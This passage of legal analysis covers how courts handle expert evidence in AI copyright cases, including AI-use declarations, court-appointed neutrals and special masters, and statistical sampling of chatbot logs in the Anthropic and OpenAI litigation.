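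Shell could also test the filter without the prompts. Suppose the model rejected 200,000 documents, and reviewers read a random 2,000 of them and found ten that Oreskes should have seen. That would suggest about 1,000 such documents among all those rejected. If most of the ten favoured Shell, its lawyers would have evidence of bias. Minerva26 reports that, by CLF's account, the model returned lists of document numbers. If those lists survive, Shell could use them to work out which documents to sample. Shell would learn more about the filter's performance from this test than from reading a prompt, though the test would cost more.

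Prompts that lawyers write have stronger protection. In the same *Concord* order that dealt with Chen's citation, van Keulen refused to make the publishers hand over records of their unsuccessful attempts, before suing, to get lyrics from Claude. She treated these as the lawyers' confidential preparation. The publishers had already produced nearly 5,000 prompt-output pairs that they relied on, and she left Anthropic free to ask later for facts behind particular claims.

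The distinction makes sense as long as the lawyers offer their results only as examples. If an expert claims that Claude reproduces lyrics easily, the failed attempts are essential evidence too, because fifty copied verses from 60 attempts support that claim much more strongly than fifty from 60,000. An expert who plans to testify about how often a system does something should therefore run new tests and save every attempt.

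### Declaring AI use in England

England is moving towards a general rule on AI use in expert reports. In February 2026, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, consulted on whether lawyers and experts need rules for using AI to prepare court documents, including expert reports (Civil Justice Council, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, 2026). Legal Futures reported that by late October the Council had recommended that they declare such use in expert reports (*Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court*, 2026).

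The proposed disclosure duty would apply when AI has produced or informed a significant part of an expert's report, according to *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026). Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, who co-chaired the working group, told experts at a conference to start disclosing their AI use immediately. She said a declaration might describe the method, confirm that AI was appropriate for the task and, in exceptional cases, name the tool.

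A court may give little weight to evidence from an expert who relied heavily on AI. In the family case *Cornwall Council v M* (2026), an independent social worker used Copilot to prepare a parenting assessment and assessments of relatives who might care for the children. According to So, the judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the evidence and could not give it much weight. When this happens, the court loses an assessment it needed, and the family may have to wait for another.

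A declaration costs much less than a dispute over prompts like the one in Connecticut, and an expert who only used AI to correct grammar would probably have nothing to declare. But it seems a mistake to expect the tool's name only in exceptional cases. If an expert used AI to sort a chatbot's logs or decide which answers contain copied text, another expert can't repeat the work without knowing the tool, its version and the prompts.

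## Appointing a neutral expert or special master

A judge who can't choose between two paid experts, or who is losing too much time to their disputes, can bring in someone neutral. American federal courts can appoint an expert to give evidence, a special master to take on part of the judge's work, or a technical adviser to explain the subject to the judge. In a case about song lyrics, the expert might measure how often a chatbot reproduces them, the master might settle which logs the developer has to search, and the adviser might explain what a temperature setting does.

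### Three roles

Evidence Rule 706 lets a judge appoint an expert at a party's request or on the judge's own initiative. The judge can ask both sides for names but doesn't have to choose from them, and the expert must agree to serve. The expert must tell both sides of any findings.

Civil Rule 53 allows a special master to do anything the parties consent to, and to handle matters before or after trial that a judge can't deal with effectively and in time (Australian Law Reform Commission, 2011). At trial, a master without the parties' consent can make or recommend findings only on issues that no jury will decide, and only in exceptional conditions or when damages are hard to calculate.

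No general federal rule covers technical advisers. Judges appoint them under a court's inherent power to do its job, according to *Court-Appointed Experts* (Cecil and Willging, 1993), a Federal Judicial Center study.

| | Court-appointed expert | Special master | Technical adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses? | The judge, who may ask the parties for names | The judge, after hearing the parties | The judge, sometimes without the parties |
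| Who pays? | In most civil cases, the parties, in shares the judge sets | One or more parties, or a fund the court controls | No general rule, so the judge has to settle it |
| Can the parties question them? | Yes, under oath, before and at trial | They can argue before the master and object to the result | Usually not |
| What weight do their views carry? | They are evidence, which the judge or jury can reject | They are rulings or recommendations, which the judge can change | They are advice, not evidence |
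| How does the judge review them? | By the same reliability test as for other experts | Normally afresh on facts and law, more leniently on procedure | No set procedure |

The most important difference is whether the parties can question the person appointed. If an adviser wrongly tells a judge that a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the mistake could decide a motion without either side hearing about it. A judge can reduce that risk by having the adviser put any explanation in writing and letting both sides respond. Cecil and Willging found that some judges had appointed accountants as experts instead of masters so that the parties could cross-examine them.

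A court can appoint the same person as both expert and special master. In *Board of Education v. CNA Insurance*, a 1987 dispute over legal costs, a New York federal court gave both roles to a former magistrate judge. In an AI case, that person could supervise the inspection of a model and then testify about it. But the parties might then have to cross-examine a witness who had already ruled on what evidence they could see, so appointing two people is safer if the parties can afford it.

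### Why judges rarely appoint experts

Cecil and Willging surveyed all 537 active federal district judges, and 431 replied. Only 86 of them, or 20 per cent, had ever appointed an expert under Rule 706, and 45 of those had done it just once. Together they had made about 225 appointments. One judge made more than 20 of them because he routinely appointed a doctor when the two sides' doctors flatly disagreed about an asbestos injury.

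Eighty-seven per cent of the judges who answered thought court-appointed experts could help in some cases. Of 81 judges asked why appointments were so rare, 50 called them an extraordinary step and 39 cited respect for the adversarial system, in which each side presents its own case. Others mentioned noticing the need too late, not knowing the procedure, or having difficulty finding or paying an expert.

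The survey began in 1988, and nobody appears to have repeated it on the same scale. A narrower count in Sidak (2013), *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts*, suggests that the practice stayed rare. It found only five published cases with a neutral economist, apart from Judge Richard Posner's patent cases and one antitrust settlement. The federal appeals court for patents has discouraged appointments, saying that courts reserve them for "rare and compelling circumstances". Rule 706 contains no such limit, and the Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Circuit Allows But Discourages Court-Appointed Experts* notes that in *Daubert* the Supreme Court reminded judges of the rule.

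Many AI disputes resemble the cases in which judges appointed someone. In 27 of the 45 single appointments, both sides already had experts, who often disagreed on almost everything. In another 13, at least one side had no expert, typically because it couldn't afford one. One judge in a software case admitted to being "in almost total ignorance" of the industry.

### What a neutral can do

In *Oracle v. Google*, a dispute over software for mobile phones, Oracle's damages estimates ranged from $1.4 billion to $6.1 billion and Google's from zero to $100 million. Judge William Alsup appointed a neutral economist in 2011 to help the jury. The useful task was to find which assumptions caused the gap, because averaging the figures would have been meaningless. The economist had to write a report, answer questions under oath before trial, and face cross-examination by each side as though the other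 had hired him.

A judge described to Cecil and Willging a case that resembles the problem of a developer controlling the evidence. The planned site of a school for disabled children was allegedly on an earthquake fault. The experts disagreed bitterly, and the defendants had refused access for tests that might have settled the question. The judge reopened the case and appointed an expert rather than ruling that the plaintiffs hadn't proved their claim. The expert recommended specific tests, which the court ordered. The tests ruled out the danger, and the judge allowed construction. A neutral expert in an AI case could likewise recommend running the disputed prompts on a retired model that only the developer could access.

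Antitrust settlements and judgments have used neutrals for longer assignments. The 2002 judgment in *United States v. Microsoft* created a technical committee of three software specialists. Microsoft chose one, the government plaintiffs chose another, and those two proposed the third. Microsoft paid for the committee, which could read the company's source code and interview its employees. The 2025 judgment over Google's search monopoly also provided for a technical committee.

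This model solves the access problem better than most court orders, but the Microsoft committee's findings were not admissible in court and its members could not testify. Those restrictions make sense for monitoring, where engineers may speak more openly if their answers can't become evidence. In a dispute over what an AI system did, they would leave the court without findings it could use.

### Udio: a master to manage the evidence

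Record companies are suing Uncharted Labs, which runs the AI music generator Udio. By December 2024, the two sides had failed to agree on a protective order or on how to search for and exchange electronic records. Judge Alvin Hellerstein decided that neither he nor a magistrate judge could deal with the case's "special needs" effectively and in time, so he appointed James Francis, a retired magistrate judge, as special master.

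Berman's *Court Appointed a Special Master to Negotiate ESI Protocol* quotes much of the order. Francis was to help the parties agree on the exchange of records, help them settle, and otherwise speed up the case. His purpose was "not to resolve disputed issues of fact or law". He could talk to each side's lawyers separately, and the two sides split his fee of $950 an hour equally. He was there as an experienced negotiator, and the order did not require him to examine Udio's model.

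The appointment did not keep the case on schedule. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Hellerstein issues Case Management Plan in UMG Recordings v. Udio* (2024), the parties were originally due to finish producing documents by May 14, 2025. In March, they still had to take a dispute over Udio's document requests to Hellerstein. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Hellerstein grants extension of discovery in UMG v. Uncharted Labs* (2025) reports that he later moved the deadline from October 10 to December 10 at both sides' request. The case might have gone even more slowly without Francis, but a master who can't make rulings saves the judge time only when the parties agree.

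### Google: the judge keeps the job

Writers and artists are suing Google, alleging that it trained its generative AI models on their work. In September 2025, they accused Google of delaying the handover of its training data by months and asked for a special master. Magistrate Judge van Keulen, who also handled the invented citation in *Concord*, refused to appoint one for the time being. *Google's 'Failure To Communicate' In AI Fight Irks IP Judge* (Atkins, 2025) reports that she was also frustrated with Google's lawyers.

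Google (2025) responded in a court filing a few days later. It had put 19 datasets, about 1,500 terabytes, on its own servers for the plaintiffs to search. It had also copied some files into a more convenient format and, in one dataset, accidentally left out a field containing web addresses, which affected about 3 per cent of the data. Google said that the original files had been readable all along and that the error had delayed the plaintiffs by nine days at most. It blamed some of the system's freezes on the plaintiffs' own searches, one of which ran for about 23 hours, and said that an engineer had ended the longest outage by getting a reviewer to reset his laptop.

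Three per cent of 1.5 petabytes is still 45 terabytes, and web addresses are an obvious way for authors to find their work. A neutral engineer could probably have tested Google's account in a day or two by opening the original files and running the same search on both copies. The judge chose a cheaper option and ordered limited practical help, and Google's engineers met the plaintiffs' experts twice in the following days. Google also agreed not to dispute that the named plaintiffs' works were in its training data when the court decided whether the case could proceed as a class action, which was more useful for that decision than a neutral's search would have been.

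It didn't help with other class members' works or with later stages. By December 2025, van Keulen had refused to make Google identify the works in its datasets, so the plaintiffs would have to search for them themselves (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Magistrate Judge van Keulen denies Plaintiffs’ motion*, 2025). According to JD Supra's *AI Copyright Cases Spotlight Key Discovery Practice Issues*, she considered such a "massive undertaking" neither proportional nor feasible so close to the end of discovery. A neutral could have been more useful here by running one agreed search whose results both sides accepted, but only if someone had proposed it months earlier.

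Van Keulen has appointed masters for narrower work. In a 2019 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, she assigned one to review the remaining documents that two people claimed were privileged. Supervising the inspection of a huge collection of data may lack the clear end that this review had.

The Udio and Google decisions probably differ less because of the technology than because of who was available to do the work. Hellerstein said he had nobody to do it, while in the Google case a magistrate judge was already doing it. A shortage of judges also explains the main discovery appointments of 2026. MLex's *Special masters assigned in US DOJ, consumers’ antitrust cases against Apple* (2026) reports that in May a federal judge in New Jersey named three special masters for two antitrust cases against Apple, citing his district's congested docket. No American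 court appears to have appointed a neutral to examine an AI model that year.

### Whether a neutral causes delay

The timing of an appointment may matter more than its type. In *Apple v. Motorola*, a patent case that had been running for more than a year, Posner asked the parties to agree on a neutral damages expert. They couldn't, so in February 2012 he nominated Sidak. Apple objected within three days. Posner eventually ordered the parties' experts to name two candidates or come to court and explain why they couldn't. The expert he then appointed never filed a report, because the case ended in May, when Posner excluded both sides' damages evidence.

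In *Brandeis University v. East Side Ovens*, Posner nominated Sidak early. Nobody objected, and Sidak delivered a 120-page report in time for the admissibility hearing. He concludes that parties are easier to satisfy before their own experts have taken positions. Sidak has an obvious interest in the practice, and two cases can't prove his conclusion, but Cecil and Willging's results are consistent with it. In 20 of the 45 single appointments, the judge waited until a trial or hearing was imminent or under way.

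Broader questions take longer to answer, even when the court appoints an expert early. Federal Judicial Center researchers described two kinds of independent panel in the litigation over silicone breast implants. A national panel of court-appointed scientists took about two years to report on whether implants caused disease. In Oregon, a judge used technical advisers to decide which expert evidence to admit, and ruled within months. The longer wait was easier to justify because the national panel's work could serve thousands of cases, but it would be hard to justify for one customer's complaint about a chatbot.

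### Courts with their own expertise

German courts treat appointing a neutral expert as normal. Under the Code of Civil Procedure, the court normally chooses the expert, sets the questions and can impose a deadline. If the parties agree on an expert, the court has to appoint that person. The parties can challenge an expert for bias and ask questions at a hearing. They can also submit reports from experts they hire, but the court treats these as part of that party's argument. A German judge therefore has one main report to work from, but a party who can't afford any technical help may not notice errors in that report.

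Chinese courts use technical investigators in intellectual property cases. Under the Supreme People's Court's 2019 rules, these investigators can help judges preserve evidence, inspect it and question the parties. They also write an opinion for the judges and can attend deliberations, but have no vote. They give a judge quick help with something like a source-code dispute, but their opinion is not public, and a party can't correct mistakes in an opinion it hasn't read.

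At the Unified Patent Court, which hears patent cases for many EU countries, technically qualified judges sit and vote alongside legally qualified ones. Appeals on technical matters normally have two technical judges on a panel of five. In many first-instance cases, either side can ask for one to join the panel. Many technical judges work part-time and also practise as patent attorneys, so the court has to watch for conflicts of interest involving their clients.

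A judge who already understands neural networks can rule sensibly on access to an AI system before anyone has inspected it, which American judges often struggle to do. But someone still has to test the model in dispute, and courts that have the power to appoint experts may not use it. Sidak cites a 2008 article that found only 25 cases in which the EU's own courts had appointed an expert.

### The objections

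Many lawyers fear that a neutral will end up deciding the case. The committee that drafted Rule 706 acknowledged the concern that a neutral can gain an undeserved "aura of infallibility". In 1977, a Minnesota state committee warned that a court-appointed expert might unfairly sway a jury, according to the Minnesota Legislature. Tennessee Courts' *Rule 706* generally forbids judges to choose their own experts on issues that a jury will decide. The fear has some basis, since Cecil and Willging found that appointed experts strongly influenced the outcome.

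Finnegan's *Experts in Patent Cases* explains that a judge can tell jurors not to give a court-appointed expert extra weight, or can withhold who made the appointment. Neither precaution seems very strong, because jurors may guess that the court appointed a witness whom both sides cross-examine. Posner sees jurors' trust in a neutral expert as an advantage, because they can take the expert's evidence partly "on faith". Doing so may be better than guessing between two hired experts, but only if the neutral expert is right.

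In a student note for a New York University law journal, Chang argues that judges should appoint technically trained special masters in some AI copyright cases. She notes that the parties can object to a master's findings, and that the judge must generally review disputed findings afresh. That is correct in law, but a judge who needed a master because the subject was too difficult may have little basis for overruling one. It would help more if the master handed over the code and data behind the findings, so that each side's expert could repeat the work.

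A neutral may also favour one side without meaning to. Apple objected that Sidak had published views that conflicted with its legal position and had written papers with Motorola's expert. Posner was confident that Sidak would be unbiased, but agreed to find someone else. Academics' ties to AI companies raise similar doubts. A panel of three reduces the effect of one person's bias, but members trained in the same few laboratories may share an assumption.

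At Francis's rate, 300 hours of a master's time would cost $285,000, or $142,500 for each side. A record company can pay that, but most individual artists can't. Chang argues that AI developers should normally pay, because their secrecy creates the need for a master, and that judges can already order this. That seems reasonable where a developer has withheld basic information, but less so where a claimant has asked for a vast search that could never affect the result. A judge could also make the developer pay at first and divide the cost again when the case ends.

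Neutrals come from the same small pool as the parties' experts, so appointing them can make the shortage worse. In the earlier example, experts can supply 20,000 hours a year, which is enough for 33 disputes if each side uses an expert for 300 hours. Adding a neutral for another 300 hours cuts the number to 22. If the neutral does the testing in those 300 hours and each side's expert spends only 50 hours checking it, the number rises to 50. Rule 706 lets the parties keep their own experts, but the judge can encourage those experts to do less by having the neutral test first and share the results.

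### What the appointment order should settle

Rule 53 requires an order appointing a master to cover the master's duties, limits on the master's authority, private conversations, review and pay. A benchbook for judges from the Academy of Court-Appointed Neutrals, ACAN, also has sections on conflicts of interest and confidentiality. An order for a neutral who will test an AI system should go into more detail, whichever rule the judge uses:

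1. **The question.** "Examine the chatbot" has no natural end. "Estimate how often this version returned at least 20 consecutive words from the listed songs between these dates" does.
2. **Powers.** The order should state whether the neutral can settle small disputes, such as a missing file or a failed login, and which decisions stay with the judge.
3. **Access.** The developer should have a deadline for providing the right model version, settings, logs and computing power, and for answering the neutral's questions.
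4. **Conflicts.** The neutral should disclose shares, consulting work, research funding, computing credits and relevant publications before the appointment, and the parties should have a week or two to object.
5. **Private conversations.** Cecil and Willging found that judges and their experts often spoke alone, usually with the parties' consent. The order should say when the neutral can do so with the judge or with one side, and require a short note of each conversation.
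6. **Records.** The neutral should save every prompt, output, setting and piece of code, including failed tests, and give both sides' experts access under the protective order.
7. **Challenges.** Both sides should see a draft and have one chance to comment. The order should also say whether the neutral will testify and how the judge will review the findings.
8. **Money.** It should set an hourly rate, a cap and each side's share, and require the judge's approval before the neutral exceeds the cap.
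9. **Secrecy.** The neutral should return or delete the developer's material afterwards and accept a reasonable limit on working for its competitors.
10. **Timing.** A fixed date for the report is more useful than a general duty to be diligent.

The judge should be able to change the appointment order later, as *Memorandum Order* (Novak, 2024) provided when it appointed a master in a Virginia case. The neutral may discover in the first week that the developer didn't keep the logs needed to answer the question, and the parties shouldn't have to pay for the rest of the plan while they argue about what to do instead.

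## Testing the system by sample

Nobody can read hundreds of millions of chatbot conversations, so an expert who has to say how often a chatbot does something examines a sample and estimates the frequency from it. In AI cases, the disputed behaviour may occur only a few times in a million conversations, so even a very large sample can contain very few examples of it.

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, the lyrics case, the publishers sought evidence from six months of Claude records, from September 22, 2023, to March 22, 2024. They wanted to know about 500 particular songs and about how often people used Claude for lyrics in general. Magistrate Judge van Keulen of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set a different method for each in her *Order Resolving Discovery Disputes* (2025). For the 317 songs with distinctive titles, Anthropic had to search for records in which the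 title appeared within 20 words of "lyrics". For general use, she ordered a "statistically significant sample" because searching everything would have been burdensome and perhaps technically impossible.

She also barred Anthropic from arguing later that the sample did not represent the six months. That was sensible, because a party that has seen a bad result has an incentive to attack the sample. The publishers had the same incentive, but the order did not bar them from making that argument.

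### How many records are enough?

The two sides couldn't agree on the size of the sample, although they used the same formula. Chen (2025), in *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal*, gives it as:

n = Z²(1 − p) / (e²p)

Here n is the number of records needed, and p is the expected share of hits, which are records that show the behaviour. The relative margin of error, e, is the uncertainty as a share of that rate. Z depends on how confident the court wants to be, and is 1.96 at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that level, about 95 in every 100 samples drawn this way would give an estimate within the margin.

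Both sides accepted that level and an expected rate of 0.00006, or 60 records per million. Anthropic proposed a margin of 25 per cent and a sample of 1 million prompt-output pairs. The publishers wanted a margin of 5 per cent and a sample of 24.5 million pairs, according to Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025). The formula gives 25.6 million for that margin, and the publishers' expert may have adjusted slightly for the size of the full dataset.

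| Relative margin | Pairs needed | Expected hits | Likely range if the true rate is 60 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.0 million | about 60 | 45 to 75 |
| 11.3% | 5.0 million | about 300 | 53 to 67 |
| 5% | 25.6 million | about 1,540 | 57 to 63 |

At the hearing, the publishers' expert accepted margins of error from 5 to 25 per cent, and Chen accepted 10 to 50 per cent. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025), van Keulen chose about 11.3 per cent, which is within both ranges, and ordered 5 million pairs. She seems to have chosen the number of pairs first and calculated the margin from it, since 5 million is the rounder number. That was reasonable, because the burden on Anthropic depended on the number of pairs.

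When the behaviour is rare, the precision depends on the number of hits, because 1 − p is almost 1 and the formula reduces to a margin of about 1.96 divided by the square root of that number. With 300 hits, the margin is 1.96 divided by 17.3, or 11.3 per cent. Halving the margin takes four times as many hits, and therefore four times as many records.

The usefulness of a sample depends on how many records it contains and how rare the event is. Its share of the dataset hardly matters, as long as that share is small. Anthropic's lawyers cited a case against the restaurant chain Chipotle in which a court accepted a 5 per cent sample of 43,000 people, or 2,150 people. That is enough to estimate how often something happened if it happened to half of them, but too few if it happened to 60 in a million. Van Keulen's 5 million pairs were a much smaller share of Claude's hundreds of millions of records,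 but at that rate they should contain about 300 hits.

Those 300 are requests for lyrics, because Chen defined the expected rate as the rate of requests. The publishers also need to know how often Claude supplied lyrics they own. If it did so for one request in ten, the sample would contain about 30 such answers and the margin would be about 36 per cent. A judge should therefore ask which event the expected rate describes before approving a sample size.

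A judge should also ask whether a smaller margin would change anything. If the publishers only want to show that lyrics were a regular use of Claude, it makes little difference whether the rate is 45 or 75 per million. The margin matters more if someone will multiply the rate by the number of records. With 500 million records, a rate of 60 per million means 30,000 requests, plus or minus 7,500 with Anthropic's margin or 1,500 with the publishers'.

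The formula doesn't determine the margin, and Chen's evidence was weakest on that choice. Chen said that statisticians widely accept a margin of 25 per cent for very rare events, but the judge struck out that paragraph because it contained an invented citation. A judge can check the paragraph's sample size with a calculator, but would have to rely on the expert and the cited research to know what statisticians accept.

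The publishers argued that only a large sample would catch unusual events, such as a founder of Anthropic using Claude to look for their lyrics. But if there were 400 million records, a sample of 24.5 million would have a 6 per cent chance of including any particular one. In March, Van Keulen had already ordered Anthropic to disclose the usernames and email addresses of its employees and agents, which was more useful because the publishers could then look for what those people had asked.

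### Equal halves from unequal periods

The publishers wanted every record from a fixed set of days before and after they sued on October 18, 2023. Chen objected that those days might not be typical, because people use Claude differently at weekends, the number of users was growing fast, and the publishers' own investigators were probably testing it around then. Anthropic wanted to draw records at random from the whole six months.

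Van Keulen ordered a random selection of 2.5 million pairs from the 27 days up to the lawsuit and another 2.5 million from the 156 days after it. Samples of equal size help show whether Claude's behaviour changed after the publishers sued. A simple random sample of the whole period would have contained far fewer records from before the lawsuit, and so would have measured Claude's earlier behaviour less precisely.

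The disadvantage is that an expert has to weight the halves, as with the half-billion records that Anthropic later had to preserve. Suppose Claude produced 40 million pairs in the first period and 360 million in the second. The expert samples 2.5 million pairs from each period and finds 250 hits in the first half of the sample and 50 in the second. The unweighted rate is 300 hits in 5 million, or 60 per million. But only a tenth of the records come from the first period, where the rate is 100 per million. The rate for the rest is 20 per million, so the correct overall rate is 28 per million (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20).

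Each half is also less precise than the whole. If the rate were 60 per million in both periods, each half would contain about 150 hits and have a margin of 16 per cent. The properly weighted overall rate would have a margin of about 14.5 per cent, instead of the 11.3 per cent in the order, because the 2.5 million pairs from the second period have to represent nine-tenths of the records. An expert who reports 11.3 per cent for the combined result has probably forgotten to account for the weighting.

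### The 20 million ChatGPT conversations

In the litigation against OpenAI, the parties first fought over the size of the sample and then over who could see it. News publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion ChatGPT conversations in May 2025, and OpenAI offered up to 20 million the next month. The publishers asked the court for 120 million before accepting 20 million.

In October, it became clear that the publishers expected to receive the whole sample, while OpenAI wanted to search it for the publishers' names and for word sequences from their articles, and hand over only the conversations that matched. For the other conversations, OpenAI offered categories that software had assigned, such as whether a conversation concerned the news.

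OpenAI had a serious reason for this proposal, since by the publishers' own estimate at least 99.994 per cent of the conversations had no specific connection to their work. But filtering would have prevented the publishers from seeing copies that the search missed, such as an article that ChatGPT had lightly reworded. It would also have prevented them from checking OpenAI's account of how people normally use ChatGPT, which is part of its fair use defence.

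Checking a random sample of the rejected conversations would not have solved the first problem. Suppose the search missed 24 copies among the roughly 20 million conversations it rejected. A sample of 20,000 would have only about a 2 per cent chance of including one. The publishers' experts had to run their own software on everything to find such rare mistakes.

Wang's *Order* of November 7, 2025, required OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed. She pointed out that OpenAI had relied on the *Concord* formula when arguing about sample size, but had not explained why she should not also take guidance from a later *Concord* order to hand over all 5 million pairs. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had offered to produce its whole sample, so the judge there never had to weigh users' privacy against a forced handover. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't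 address the problem of missed copies.

Judge Stein upheld Wang's orders in January 2026. According to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he accepted that the limit of 20 million logs, the removal of identifying details and the existing protective order adequately protected users. *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* reports that he also excused Wang for not explaining why she rejected the search proposal, because she had explained why she ordered the full sample. He reviewed her orders only for clear mistakes, so his ruling does not establish that producing the full sample was the best choice.

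A compromise might have given the publishers nearly as much while exposing far fewer private conversations. Their experts could have used a secured machine to run any software they liked on all 20 million conversations, including software that looks for reworded articles. People would have read only the matches and a small random sample of the rest.

On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers another 88 million conversations, from before the company introduced a filter to block copied articles and books, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these conversations as "recently discovered". With the original 20 million, the total is 108 million.

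OpenAI says it stores tens of billions of conversations. If that means at least 20 billion, the original sample is at most 0.1 per cent of them and the larger collection at most about 0.5 per cent. The sample's omissions may be a problem, though its small share of the total, as in *Concord*, is not one in itself. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the original 20 million conversations cover December 2022 to November 2024 and exclude temporary chats, deleted chats and those from ChatGPT's Enterprise version for businesses. The other 88 million came from a batch that OpenAI happened to find, so adding them does not produce a random sample of 108 million.

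### What the conversations showed

The results appeared in the September 2026 requests for summary judgment. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) reports that the company's expert found 24 conversations in the 20 million that repeated text from the publishers' articles word for word, a rate of 0.00012 per cent. The experts for the *Times* and a group of daily newspapers found a similar rate, 0.00011 per cent. The longest passages OpenAI mentions were 29 and 43 words long.

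"Extremely rare" accurately describes what the average user sees, but at the same rate, 20 billion conversations would include about 24,000 with copied text. That estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only 24 hits, and the likely range is about 15,000 to 36,000. If the publishers had obtained 120 million conversations at the same rate, they could have expected 144 hits and a margin of error of about 16 per cent instead of 40. Their request for the larger sample looks more reasonable now than it did when they expected hundreds of relevant conversations in a sample of 20 million.

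The rate also depends on what the expert counts. In a companion brief about authors' books, OpenAI (2026) says its expert searched 95 million outputs from the same 20 million conversations and found 14 that repeated text exactly or almost exactly. It gives the rate as 0.00007 per cent, which is 14 divided by the number of conversations. Dividing by the number of outputs gives 0.000015 per cent, about a fifth of that. Either figure is defensible, but the parties should choose one before anyone knows the results. Comparing the ChatGPT rates with the 60 per million in *Concord* is misleading for the same reason, since that figure is based on prompt-output pairs and on requests for lyrics rather than copied text.

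The authors' side reported 31 instances of copying in 108 million conversations, which OpenAI calls an even smaller rate. These older conversations predate the filter, so one might expect more copying in them. The lower rate could mean that early users rarely asked for book passages, that the filter made little difference, or that the two sides' experts defined copying differently. To find out, one expert would have to apply the same definition to both sets.

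No judge has yet decided what these numbers mean for the publishers' claims about ChatGPT's outputs. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that the publishers asked for judgment on outputs only against Microsoft, OpenAI's partner. They said that question was not ready to be decided against OpenAI until the court ruled on their request for sanctions.

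### When the expert finds nothing

OpenAI's expert also ran his own test. He wrote prompts about 710 randomly selected articles and found no copied text in more than 68,000 outputs. The true rate could still be above zero, because a sample can easily miss a rare event.

By the statisticians' "rule of three", if a sample of n independent records contains no hits, the true rate of hits is probably below 3/n. At a higher rate, a sample with no hits would be surprising. If the rate is p, the chance of no hits is (1 − p) to the power of n, which falls to 5 per cent when p is almost exactly 3/n.

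For 68,000 outputs, the limit is 3/68,000, or about 0.0044 per cent, which is 37 times the rate OpenAI's expert found in real conversations. The test with no hits is therefore weaker evidence that copying is rare than the much larger sample with 24 hits.

Even that limit assumes that the outputs were independent, which they were not. There were about 96 for each article, and a model that can't recite an article on the first attempt probably can't on the next 95 either. Counting articles instead would be safer, and gives a limit of 3/710, or about 0.4 per cent. PPC Land reports that the publishers are suing over more than 10.8 million articles. If the 710 were a simple random sample of those, the test would be consistent with ChatGPT repeating text from as many as 45,000 of them in response to prompts like the expert's.

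### Prompts that one side chose

The 710 articles were random, but the expert decided what to ask about each one, so the results can't show what happens when ordinary users write their own questions. The same limit applies to tests that produce many hits.

Experts for the *Times*, the daily newspapers and the publisher Ziff Davis used more than 250 million prompts to try to make OpenAI's models recite articles. They also used models closed to the public and settings unavailable in ChatGPT. OpenAI says they obtained parts of fewer than 2.6 per cent of the publishers' articles, and on average less than 4.4 per cent of the text of each. In the authors' case, an expert mostly gave the models passages from the books and told them to continue. After more than 5.3 million prompts, the longest result was 1,899 consecutive words of *A Game of Thrones*.

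These tests are good evidence that the models stored some of the text, even though random conversations might never reveal that. But the tests can't show how often users received the text, even with more than twice as many prompts as the publishers have conversations.

OpenAI tested hostile prompts too, but on only 19 articles, one from each news outlet in the case. It reports that more than 9,400 prompts recovered an average of 2.3 per cent of the text. Nineteen articles are too small a sample to support strong conclusions about millions, and choosing one from each outlet gives a small website the same influence on the average as the *Times*, which has six million articles.

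Courts have also had to decide whether a party that chooses its prompts must disclose the ones that failed. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a magistrate judge found that authors had given up the right to keep their unsuccessful prompts and account settings private. In August 2024, the district judge disagreed and gave the prompts stronger protection because they revealed the lawyers' ideas about how to question ChatGPT. Van Keulen followed that decision in *Concord* in May 2025 when she refused Anthropic's request for the publishers' failed prompts.

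Anthropic had argued that it needed the publishers' failed attempts to answer their allegation of copying on a "massive scale". Van Keulen thought it was too early to know how the publishers would prove the scale, but the same day she ordered a random sample of real users' records. If the publishers rely on that sample, their own failed attempts have little bearing on the rate of copying.

A court whose only evidence is output from selected prompts may find that copying happened but be unable to say how much. That was roughly the result in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, which England's High Court decided in November 2025. Getty, a photo agency, complained that the image generator Stable Diffusion produced pictures bearing its watermarks. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith found some trade mark infringement by early versions, but called her findings "historic and extremely limited in scope". She could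 not tell how often real users had received such images. Getty's claim about two later versions failed because she had no evidence that any user in the UK had received a watermarked image from them.

### How a large sample can still mislead

A larger sample reduces the effect of chance but does not correct mistakes in how the expert chose or labelled the records. One such mistake is counting the publishers' investigators as ordinary users. They tested Claude before the publishers sued, and their prompts are in Anthropic's logs. In the earlier example, the first period contained 40 million pairs. At 60 per million, ordinary users would have made 2,400 requests for lyrics. If investigators added another 2,400, the apparent rate would double. Van Keulen ordered Anthropic to identify the publishers' prompts where it knows of them, so an expert can exclude those.

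A sample can also cover the right people but the wrong period. ChatGPT conversations from after OpenAI introduced its filter can't show what users received before it, which is why the 88 million older conversations were useful. If a developer changed the model halfway through the period, the expert should report a separate rate for each version, because an average may not be accurate for either.

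The result also depends on what counts as copying, since software that matches word sequences misses paraphrases. The lawyers should settle the definition before the expert starts, but even parties on the same side may choose different ones. The *Times* and the daily newspapers counted an article as copied for training only if at least 80 per cent of its three-word sequences appeared in OpenAI's copy and the two texts shared a sequence of 16 words. Ziff Davis used a different test with two levels, according to PPC Land, so an article could pass one test and fail the other.

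False alarms matter more when hits are this rare. Even one wrong flag per million would produce 20 false hits in 20 million conversations, almost as many as the 24 hits that OpenAI's expert reported. Checking each flagged conversation by hand removes most false hits but does not find the copies the software missed. An expert can estimate how many it missed by hiding known copies among the records and counting how many the software finds.

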